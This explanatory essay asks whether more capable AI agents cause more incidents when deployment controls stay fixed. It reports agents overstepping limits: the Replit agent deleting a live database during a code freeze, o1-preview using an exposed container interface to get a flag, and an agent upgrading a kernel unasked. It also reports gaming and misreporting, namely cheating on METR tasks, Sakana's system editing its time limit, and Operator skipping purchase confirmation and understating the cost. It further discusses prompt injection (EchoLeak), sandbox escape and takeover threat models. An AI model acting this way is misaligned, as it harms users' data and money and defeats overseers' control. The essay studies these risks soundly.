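# Do More Capable AI Agents Cause More Incidents When Deployment Controls Stay the Same?

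## What does it mean to hold controls fixed?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or an email account. People use agents to write software, compile research and make purchases. Because an agent acts on real machines and accounts, a bad decision can do damage without a person carrying it out. Whoever deploys an agent therefore sets controls on what it may access and when it must ask for permission. Developers replace the models inside agents every few months. If the new model is more capable and the controls stay the same, harm could become more or less likely, depending partly on what "stay the same" means.

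Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can change the model while keeping its controls fixed. OpenAI's *Config basics* shows a settings file with separate lines for the model, the approval policy (when Codex pauses to ask before running a command) and the sandbox (which files and network connections those commands can reach). The sample file sets the model to GPT-5.5. OpenAI will remove that model from Codex on 14 October 2026 for people who sign in through a subscription, and has pointed them to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. Someone who changes only the model line then has a more capable agent under the same approval policy and sandbox. Under the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, that agent has no network access and typically cannot reach beyond the current project folder. Model replacements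 also affect agents that run unattended. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex in August, it told users to update their custom agents and scheduled tasks as well.

For the user, only the model has changed, but OpenAI changed other things too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that monitor the model's output as it is written and can cut off an unsafe answer, and cyber safeguards that block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI had also deployed earlier models with extra cautious prompting to stop them overwriting users' data, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work without that prompting. This comparison therefore combines a new model with several added controls and one removed control. The same document reports a cleaner comparison, in which OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6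 Sol rewrite only the last turn, and graded the results automatically. The inputs were identical, so only the model differed. But those were chats, and one turn of a chat is a poor substitute for testing an agent whose every action changes what it sees next.

### Capability and autonomy

Capability means what an agent can achieve when it tries, and it is usually measured by the difficulty and length of the tasks the agent completes. This measure can include a judgement about the agent's conduct. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. Those attempts were more frequent than in any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. (OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.)

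Autonomy means how much an agent may do without human approval. The deployer sets it, and it can change while the agent's ability stays the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows this with a single agent that keeps the same model, tools and computer and gets the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The paper describes the agent at five levels of autonomy that differ only in the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The Codex swap is the reverse case, in which ability changes and the approval rule stays the same.

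In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil base a company's approval process on this separation. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature first. They grade each agent on one five-step scale for what it can do and on another for what it may do. They describe a data-engineering agent in use at the company that they rated high on capability but deliberately held to a lower level of permission. The two scales are linked in one way, because capability sets a ceiling. A model that can only recognise patterns when called cannot run a workflow, even if its owner permits it.

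In practice, people blur capability and autonomy, partly because autonomy is hard to measure. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found no standard way to classify degrees of autonomy. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks. A finding that "more autonomous" agents do more harm may therefore reflect the agents' ability, their permissions, or a mixture that nobody has separated.

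Deployment controls are the limits on an agent: permissions, isolation from other systems, approval steps, monitoring, and ways to undo its actions. Approval steps determine how autonomously the agent can act, so holding controls fixed also holds autonomy fixed. The ways to undo an action depend on the setting as much as on the agent. Zheng and colleagues classify a coding agent's changes to a version-control system as reversible, and commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible.

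### Incidents and the routes to them

An incident is an event in which an agent's actions cause harm, and a near miss is one in which harm was possible but did not occur. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the OECD's longer definition, in which an AI incident leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD's closest term to "near miss" is "hazard", meaning something that could plausibly lead to an incident, but a hazard can also be an ongoing condition in which nothing has happened yet.

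This distinction is awkward to apply. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues call their case study "EchoLeak Incident", but their account doesn't describe any customer losing data. By the definitions above, it was a hazard or a near miss, so anyone counting incidents has to decide how to classify it.

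Agents cause incidents in three ways. The simplest is a mistake, a harmful action that comes from misunderstanding or poor execution. Ezell and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that adds payments to a website, misunderstands what a subscription is, and never writes the code for recurring charges. The assistant stays within its permissions, so a sandbox would not prevent the mistake, but a reviewer might catch it.

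Overreach is an action beyond what the agent was authorised to do, taken in pursuit of its task. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes overreach by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. When the model hit a technical obstacle, it occasionally ignored user instructions and commonsense norms to get round it, even where the workaround could do damage. It usually did so openly, and usually to finish the assigned work.

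Finally, a person can deliberately cause an incident. An attacker can hijack an agent by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, as in EchoLeak. The agent's own user can also ask for something harmful, such as a targeted phishing email. Anthropic's report expressly excludes both "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse. Its conclusions about risk cover overreach and the possibility of a model with hidden aims, not everything that can go wrong with an agent.

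A route describes what kind of event happened, but not why. To explain why, Ezell and colleagues offer a framework adapted from accident investigation in aviation and other safety-critical fields, where analysts trace an accident back through a chain of causes. The framework sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

- System factors belong to the agent as built and stay the same wherever it runs: training data and feedback, learning methods, the standing instructions known as the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
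- Contextual factors belong to the particular deployment: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, what information reached it.
- Cognitive errors are failures in observing, understanding, deciding or carrying out. They come last in the chain, closest to the harm, and the system and the context give rise to them.

The authors add that the cognitive labels describe behaviour and imply no human-like mind.

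EchoLeak involved all three kinds of factor. Copilot's scaffolding did not filter the malicious input or catch the leaking output (system). The attacker's email sat in an inbox that Copilot could read (context). And Copilot either failed to tell the hidden command from a real request or recognised the command and complied anyway (cognitive). Public advisories don't establish which of these happened. The difference matters because a more capable model might well be better at recognising the command but no less willing to obey it. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need activity logs and the model's written reasoning to tell which occurred, but incident databases built on news articles and voluntary submissions contain neither.

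In this framework, swapping the model changes part of the system, because the new model was trained differently. Tool access and sandbox settings stay the same, as does the scaffolding if the deployer leaves it alone. What a deployer calls "the controls" therefore includes parts of both the context and the system, and cognitive errors may increase or decrease while those controls stay fixed. The paper warns that its categories overlap (a reward function is part of the system, but it encodes the task) and advises putting each factor in the category that best points to a remedy.

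### Attempts and successes

The factors behind overreach can be combined in a small formula. Its main division comes from Anthropic, which says that for a model to cause harm, "it must attempt the harmful action, and the action must succeed". Anthropic assessed the two parts separately. It judged whether Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful from audits of the model's behaviour, a pilot period of internal use and monitoring of the training data. It judged whether an attempt would succeed from the design and coverage of Anthropic's monitoring and security. Tests of whether the model could act covertly informed both judgements, because a model that can do so is harder to catch, and the evidence that it means no harm is weaker. Anthropic then assessed six pathways to serious harm, including the model copying its own weights to an outside server and planting back doors in code. For each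 pathway, it graded the mitigating factors as weak or moderate and did not multiply probabilities.

Two more factors turn the split into a count:

expected incidents = runs × chance of an opportunity × attempt rate × success rate of attempts

An opportunity is a run in which stepping outside the limits would help the agent finish its task, such as when it needs a software package and the network is off. The attempt rate is the share of opportunities in which the agent tries to step outside the limits. An attempt succeeds if it gets past the controls and takes effect.

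In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 runs, and 100 of them offer an opportunity. The old model makes an attempt in 2% of those 100 runs, and 5% of its attempts succeed, which gives 0.1 expected incidents. The new model makes an attempt in only 1%, but 40% of its attempts succeed, which gives 0.4 expected incidents. To match the old model, it would have to make attempts in no more than 0.25% of its opportunities. The new model would look safer in a test that recorded only attempts, even though its expected number of incidents is four times as high.

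Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview. It said the model appeared to be the best aligned it had released, and put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", mainly because the model was more capable, including at working around restrictions. This is a developer's judgement of its own product, and parts of the report are redacted. It is also not a clean test of fixed controls, because Anthropic's monitoring had improved since the previous model and its staff were giving the new one more autonomy.

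The formula makes three simplifications that could matter. First, it allows one attempt per opportunity, whereas an agent on a long run can try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so persistence alone could produce the new model's figure. Attempts are seldom independent, though, because whatever blocks the first usually blocks the rest. Second, the formula counts every success as an incident, although many unauthorised actions harm nobody. Third, the chance of an opportunity need not stay at 10%, because a stronger agent gets harder tasks and may notice ways round an obstacle that the old one would have missed.

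### Fixed in form, fixed in strength

Controls can be fixed in form, meaning that the settings, software and approval rule stay the same, or fixed in strength, meaning that they have the same chance of stopping an attempt whoever makes it. In the invented example, the controls were fixed only in form. The sandbox stopped 95% of the old model's attempts but 60% of the new model's, and the expected number of incidents rose to four times the old figure. Had the sandbox still stopped 95% of the new model's attempts, the expected number would have been 0.05, half the old figure. In this example, the same behaviour by the new model therefore leads to more incidents than before if controls are fixed in form, and fewer if they are fixed in strength.

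Some controls probably keep their strength as agents improve. Even a highly skilled agent can't find a password on a machine that doesn't contain it. Other controls depend on the agent failing to notice something. Anthropic acknowledged that its sandboxes might sometimes be misconfigured in a way that would let "an attacker as competent as Mythos Preview" escape. Such a gap can be harmless for years and start to matter when a model able to exploit it arrives, even if nobody has changed the settings. Anthropic relied on either sandboxing or classifiers that block actions for its most autonomous internal uses, and it thought Mythos Preview could likely bypass at least one of them. It advised that, for future models, "it is not enough to maintain risk mitigations as capabilities increase".

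A deployer can see a control's form in the settings file. Its strength shows only when an agent tries to get past it, which is rare in ordinary use. At the old model's rates in the example, a deployer would wait an average of 10,000 runs for a single incident. Measuring strength therefore takes testers who deliberately provoke attempts. When people ask whether a better model is riskier under the same controls, the useful reading of "the same" is "the same in form", because assuming equal strength leaves out half of the problem.

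### Per action, per task, per year

The answer can also depend on the denominator used for the incident rate, such as actions or tasks. In another invented pair of models, the new model is one-fifth as likely to cause an incident with any single action, but it takes on longer tasks and is given more of them.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per action | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
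| Actions per task | 20 | 200 |
| Incidents per task | 1 in 500 | 1 in 250 |
| Tasks per year | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected incidents per year | 2 | 20 |

The new model is safer per action, twice as risky per task and ten times as risky per year. The table only adds up small risks and ignores how errors can compound over a long run. If a 200-action task does the work of ten short ones, the new model is five times safer for the same amount of work. All of these figures are correct, but a developer comparing two models will care about the risk per action or per unit of work, while an insurer will care about the risk per year. Exposure includes the number of runs, how long they last and what they can reach, and the number of runs can grow even when a deployer changes no controls.

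None of these rates measures how bad an incident is. An overwritten file that version control restores in a minute counts as one incident, and so does a wrong command to a chemical plant. Anthropic's report treats the potential magnitude of an impact and its likelihood under separate headings, and the two can move in opposite directions. A more capable agent might cause fewer incidents but worse ones, because it can carry a wrong plan further.

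## Why might a more capable agent be safer, and why might it not?

A more capable agent might cause fewer incidents because it makes fewer errors, is better at inferring unstated limits, and can be trained more effectively to respect limits. For example, it is more likely to understand that a request to "free up some disk space" doesn't permit deleting the only copy of the accounts. But developers choose how much safety training to give each model, and a weak model may get much more than a strong one. So when a newer model behaves better, the improvement may come from its ability, its safety training, or both.

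### Fewer errors

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, came close to testing the claim about errors with controls held fixed. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, using the same agent software and tools for every model within each set. One set was GAIA, 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing and handling files. The other was 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. The models dated from early 2024 to mid-2026.

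A language model checked the τ-bench runs for violations such as changing a booking without authority, skipping the identity check or charging the wrong amount. The most recent models had markedly fewer violations, and the most capable model from each company had the best record. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model.

Reliability improved much less, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Reliability here means whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, copes with faults and rephrased requests, and can predict when it is likely to fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task. The consistency measure may also overrate weak models. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency is (2p − 1)², so an agent that always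 fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what kind of errors remain. They put the same questions to a model at least 30 times each and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's errors can be split into bias, the tendency to get a question wrong the same way every time, and variance, the tendency to get it wrong differently from run to run. In one study of the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors on easy questions became more consistent, but on the hardest questions the share due to variance stayed level or rose, a trend the researchers call noisy. The share due to variance also grew when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers expect future failures to look more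 like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Erratic failures can become less common even as their share of errors rises. If a model's error falls from 0.40 to 0.20 while the share due to variance rises from 50% to 70%, the error due to variance falls from 0.20 to 0.14. The premise therefore mostly holds on a given task. But the remaining errors are harder to anticipate, and a rule written after one failure may not catch the next.

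### Limits nobody stated

Agents are still poor at inferring unstated limits. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios in which a request looks simple but carries a hidden constraint, such as someone's privacy, that the agent could discover by looking around first. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them. This leaves much room for improvement, but the top score alone does not show whether more capable agents do better.

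*LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers over long plans, provides some evidence that more capable agents are safer. Models that were better at following instructions generally completed more of their runs safely, most clearly among proprietary models. *LPS-Bench* attributes this to better instruction following, reasoning and safety tuning, so the result doesn't separate the effects of capability and training. It also excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. The comparison therefore omits cases where a weak agent breaks down before it can do any damage, although such failures would prevent harm in a real deployment.

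Even the most capable agent cannot infer some limits on what it should do. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context do not determine which actions the user wants. For example, "clear out the old customer records" could mean archiving them or deleting them. A more capable agent might resolve the ambiguity by finding the company's retention policy in another folder. If there is no policy, the agent has to ask or guess. Greater capability may help it notice the ambiguity, but whether it then asks depends on how its developer trained it.

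### Knowing a limit and respecting it

An agent can recognise a limit and cross it anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability, and their results distinguish fairly well between recognising a limit and staying within it. They combined 26 chat models' scores on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions, into one capability score per model. Then they compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means safer. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings agree completely, and −100% means that one reverses the other.

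| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | States a confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
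| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

More capable models did much better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can identify a moral consideration, but worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure what a model tends to do. The authors suggest this distinction between knowledge and propensity, but warn against relying on it without measuring each benchmark. The negative correlation for MACHIAVELLI reflects small differences in behaviour, since scores differed little between models. The one for WMDP is negative almost by definition, because the benchmark counts dangerous knowledge as unsafe and so gives more knowledgeable models worse scores.

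Ren and colleagues conclude that more capable models are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm if used maliciously, so overall risk does not necessarily fall. The models they studied date from 2024 or earlier and mostly answered questions rather than taking actions.

Later work with newer models finds weak correlations between capability and safety, some positive and some negative. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models as agents, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of chat quality, which is a crude measure of what an agent can do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that the magnitude of the correlation between capability and misalignment fell from 0.45 among the first 21 models to 0.16 among 40, although the uncertainty was wide enough to include the earlier figure. Within individual companies, the correlations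 varied in sign and averaged near zero, while models from different companies with similar capability scores differed in safety. This pattern would be expected if a company's training choices mattered more than capability, but the study does not establish causation, and its capability measure may miss skill at acting as an agent.

The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance even seems to have reversed. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were less resistant, whereas in the newer audit capability and resistance have a correlation of +0.34 across 41 models, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60. The tests differ, so this may not be a real reversal. If it is, the safety training that developers have added since 2024 would be a natural explanation.

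Two other findings suggest that training explains some of the improvement in safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, reports that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than capability growth alone would predict. In the reliability study, rule-breaking fell and calibration improved, both noticeably, while consistency hardly changed. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign that developers deliberately trained agents to follow rules and be well calibrated. If greater capability alone explained the gains, consistency should have risen too.

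The third premise requires the same safety training to work better on a more capable model, but none of this shows whether it does. Testing it would mean giving models of different ability identical safety training and putting them in the same deployment, but companies usually change the training and the deployment along with the model.

### When the goal leaves out a limit

But a more capable agent could be less safe if its goal leaves out something its owner wants. Suppose an agent's goal is only to get a program's tests to pass, and the owner would also like it to stay away from the live customer database. The goal gives the agent no reason to stay away, and any barrier in front of the database is one more obstacle to passing the tests. A weak agent probably never finds a way to pass the tests through the database, but a stronger agent finds more ways to pass them, and the quickest may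 be one the owner would have forbidden.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) modeled such gaps mathematically before today's agents existed. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. The person gives a robot a proxy goal that includes only J of the L attributes (J < L), and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that proxy.

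Their first theorem is that if a process settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of those attributes slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy score, so the process could not have settled yet.

The lowest possible value might still be tolerable, but a second theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute has diminishing returns. Then, for any level of value, the robot eventually takes the person below that level if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the robot uses. The paper's example is a content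 feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being but optimise only the first two. Total value rises for a while and then drops quickly, and the same happens with any other pair.

In a smaller example with the same structure, an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between speed (s) and caution (c). The true value of its work is √s + √c, but the agent maximises only √s.

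| Speed, caution | Agent's score (√s) | True value (√s + √c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5, 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9, 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10, 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the agent is too slow, and moving effort from caution to speed raises both the true value and the agent's score. Past the even split, each further unit of effort moved to speed lowers the true value, although the agent's score keeps rising. The last unit lowers the true value by 0.84, more than the previous four units combined, and raises the agent's score by only 0.16. Someone who had watched a series of agents too weak to get past the even split would have seen only improvement.

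A control can set a minimum level of caution. If the deployer reserves 4 units that the agent cannot touch, the agent stops at (6, 4), where the true value is 4.45, no matter how strong it is. The control's effect then depends on whether a stronger agent can gain access to the reserved units.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The robot can leave unmentioned attributes as it found them, which is hard to enforce when nobody has listed them. Alternatively, the person can revise the goal at regular intervals. In the model, regular revision guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. If controls stay fixed, a faster agent could violate the second condition because the person would not revise the goal any more often.

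The theorems compare the same robot early and late in its work. Using them to compare weak and strong agents requires assuming that a stronger agent gets further along the same path in the time it has.

### Thresholds in simple systems

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested that assumption by varying the agent. They trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The networks worked in four simulations: road traffic, a city's COVID policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards that each differed from the true reward in some way, then trained networks on them, varying network size widely as well as training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned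 a lower true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold.

The clearest threshold appeared in a simulation of cars merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but average commute time also rose because the stopped cars never arrived. The smaller networks' behaviour gave no hint of this. Such failures can occur even when the proxy isn't obviously bad, since proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases tested.

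The other cases are more mixed. In Riverraid, the agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and scored more points, so greater capability did no harm. In the insulin simulation, larger networks gave patients more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The study counts this as a failure because it defines the true reward as the cost to a patient of limited means, though a doctor might well prefer the larger network.

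Both works study simple systems that differ considerably from modern agents. Pan and colleagues trained their networks only in one simulation and directly on the faulty reward. A language-model agent has broad training and gets its task in words, often with written limits. The closer parallel is probably with how agents are trained, because developers must also specify what counts as success. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which the reward gives even slight credit for reaching an intermediate goal, and the highest-scoring policy stays at that goal and never moves on to what the designer wanted.

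Hägele and colleagues' results support both sides. An agent whose failures on hard tasks are mostly erratic does not closely resemble the single-minded optimiser in the theorems. But Hägele and colleagues also conclude that research on faulty goals and gamed rewards becomes relatively more important, because they consider a consistent hidden aim the less likely problem.

### The model or the deployment

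*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, focuses mainly on hidden aims and gives three reasons to expect risk to grow. More capable models are more likely to deceive their developers strategically, partly because more of their reasoning may happen where nobody can read it. People will also use them more and give them wider access. Finally, they will be better at sabotage, escaping control and, in the extreme, taking power.

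Holding controls fixed removes wider access from this list, and heavier use raises the number of incidents per year without making any one run more dangerous. Of the remaining factors, a greater tendency to deceive would raise the attempt rate in the formula for expected incidents, and greater skill at sabotage or escape would raise the success rate of attempts. Redwood Research bases both claims on reasoning about how such models might work and does not measure either effect.

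The post also gives rough estimates of the risk. AI systems that make AI research three times as fast would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover, rising to 5% at ten times as fast and 25% at full automation. These guesses assume that the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. They also include the effect of the wider access that such systems would get, so they overstate the effect of capability alone. Because they concern catastrophe, they are of little use for predicting smaller incidents such as deleted files or wrong refunds.

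Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the reliability study, argue in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* that the question of how safe a model is has no clear meaning until someone specifies where and how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which can be an ordinary message about a deadline. The malicious part is the page it links to, which the model never sees, so even a more capable model would lack the information it needs to refuse. They would rely mainly on email scanners and lists of blocked addresses instead. Established safety engineering takes the same approach. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits, whereas work on frontier AI usually assesses the model apart from any use.

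Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they say that it applies "less strongly" to accidents, gamed rewards and prompt injection, which cover much of what goes wrong with agents. They also don't call alignment training useless. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, proposes placing some safety measures in the model and others in the system around it. The reliability study supports that compromise, because the rate of rule-breaking changed a good deal between models given the same tools and tasks. The essay's argument still applies to agents in that the effect of a model swap can depend on where the agent is deployed. For example, an agent's improved ability to find workarounds matters less in a sandbox with no network than in an account that can make payments.

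### Three possible curves

If the case for safety is right, incidents per opportunity should fall as capability rises, provided the controls keep the same form. Evidence for this would be a series of models in one deployment whose attempt rate drops faster than their success rate climbs. That drop might still be due to safety training, so attributing it to capability would require finding it among models that had the same safety training.

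Incidents should rise with capability if omitted limits and workarounds have the strongest effect. The increase should then appear mainly on tasks where crossing a limit helps the agent finish, with little change on other tasks. If writing the limit into the goal removes most of the increase, the omission was the cause. If the increase persists even when the agent can restate the limit correctly, the cause is what training taught the agent to value, and Redwood Research's worry becomes more plausible.

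If incidents rose with capability and then fell, mid-range agents would be the most dangerous. This could happen if the weakest agents cannot get past the controls, mid-range agents can but misjudge what their owners would accept, and the strongest can but hold back. Detecting this pattern requires testing agents of at least three capability levels on the same tasks. Showing that the strongest agents held back also requires evidence that they could have got past the controls, since otherwise the controls may have stopped them.

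In the speed and caution example, harm falls until the even split and rises afterwards, which matches none of these curves over the full range. A test that ended at the even split would have favoured the falling curve. A fall across all the models tested so far therefore cannot rule out a threshold just beyond the strongest of them. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, there may be no single curve, and two models whose ranking reverses between deployments would be evidence for that.

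## What went wrong with AI agents from 2023 to 2025?

In 2023 the typical AI agent failed by making no progress on its task, but by late 2025 agents were deleting databases and wiping hard drives. Most of the evidence comes from users who described their own losses online, usually without publishing a full log. Outsiders also used agents to cause harm in these years, as with EchoLeak, the tampered Amazon Q coding assistant and the GTG-1002 spying campaign, but the cases below involved no attacker.

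### Broad aims in 2023

In March 2023, Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a role and a few goals, which could be as broad as increasing the user's net worth. GPT-4 proposed a step, and the program carried it out and sent the result back to GPT-4 for the next step. Auto-GPT could search the web, write files and run code. It asked for approval before each step unless the user switched on "continuous mode".

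Most runs ended without a useful result. The agent repeated searches it had already done, lost track of what it had found, and split goals into smaller goals that it never finished. The harm was usually the money users paid OpenAI for calls to GPT-4.

ChaosGPT was a copy of Auto-GPT that an anonymous user set up in April 2023 with goals that included destroying humanity. The user turned on continuous mode, which let the agent act without approval. The agent looked up the most powerful nuclear weapons, tried to enlist a second agent running on the weaker GPT-3.5, which declined, and posted threats on Twitter until the platform suspended the account. It did no known damage beyond the posts.

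The agent's aim was about as harmful as possible, and nobody was approving its steps. GPT-4 couldn't turn the aim into a workable plan, but even a much better planner would not have obtained a nuclear weapon with a search engine and a Twitter account. So even in this case, both low skill and narrow access kept the agent from achieving its aim.

### Workarounds in 2024

In September 2024 Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, asked his AI agent to find his desktop on his home network and connect to it from his laptop, because he didn't know the desktop's address. Neowin describes the agent as a Python wrapper around Anthropic's Claude. Shlegeris then walked away. After the agent had found the desktop and logged in, it upgraded a batch of software, including the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system. It also edited the settings of the boot loader, the program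 that starts the system. Shlegeris came back partway through and, amused, let it continue, after which the desktop would no longer boot.

The agent could run any command that Shlegeris could, without approval. A bad boot setting doesn't erase files, and someone who knows Linux can usually repair it, so the damage was probably some lost time. Neowin reports that Shlegeris also asked for software updates, but his own post mentions only the request to connect. If he had asked for updates, breaking the desktop would have been only a mistake. Since he hadn't, the agent overreached by starting the upgrade, then made a mistake while carrying it out.

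A month earlier, the Tokyo company Sakana AI had announced The AI Scientist, which uses language models to carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024) dates the company's blog post to 13 August. The system wrote and ran its own experiments, and Sakana's program stopped any that ran past a time limit. In some runs, the system then tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

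Sakana's researchers attributed this partly to their own set-up, which had very little sandboxing. In another run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and processes multiplied until a person stepped in. In a third, it saved a copy of its work at every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. These two look like ordinary programming errors. It is less clear whether the system exceeded its authority in the time-limit case, because its job was to edit experiment code and the prompt in the version Sakana released never mentions a time limit.

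In a "capture the flag" security test, OpenAI asked o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. The program was supposed to run in a container, an isolated environment on a host machine, but a bug had stopped the container from starting. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, the model scanned the network for the program and found that a misconfiguration had left the host's interface for managing containers open. It tried to work out why the container was broken, then used the interface to start a new copy with a command that printed the flag.

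The incident harmed nobody, and OpenAI regarded it as the sort of troubleshooting it expects from such models. But the company also noted that o1-preview had met an otherwise impossible goal by acquiring more access. The model had no instruction to leave the host alone, and the isolation OpenAI relied on was flawed.

### Purchases and deletions in 2025

OpenAI launched Operator, an agent with its own web browser, in January 2025. The launch demonstration included buying groceries on the delivery site Instacart, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*. Soon afterwards, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and he described what followed in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025).

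Fowler logged Operator in to his grocery delivery accounts without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at one shop, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, and he left his computer. A few minutes later, his card app notified him of a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, though Operator reported $19.68. The eggs arrived, and Fowler mentions no refund.

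OpenAI required Operator to ask the user to confirm any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, but Operator skipped that step. OpenAI told Fowler it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this wasn't the only time. The wording also suggests that the confirmation depended on the agent asking for one, and that nothing outside the model blocked the payment.

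The best-documented case of the year is the Replit deletion in July. Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", or building software by describing it in plain language. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, spent nine days using Replit's agent to build an app for his members. The Stack reports that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

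According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that the agent used one database for both development and the live app, when Lemkin had assumed there were two. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code or the live system, but the freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. During the freeze, the agent deleted the database, which held 1,206 executive records and about as many company profiles. Fortune (2025) gives much the same figures.

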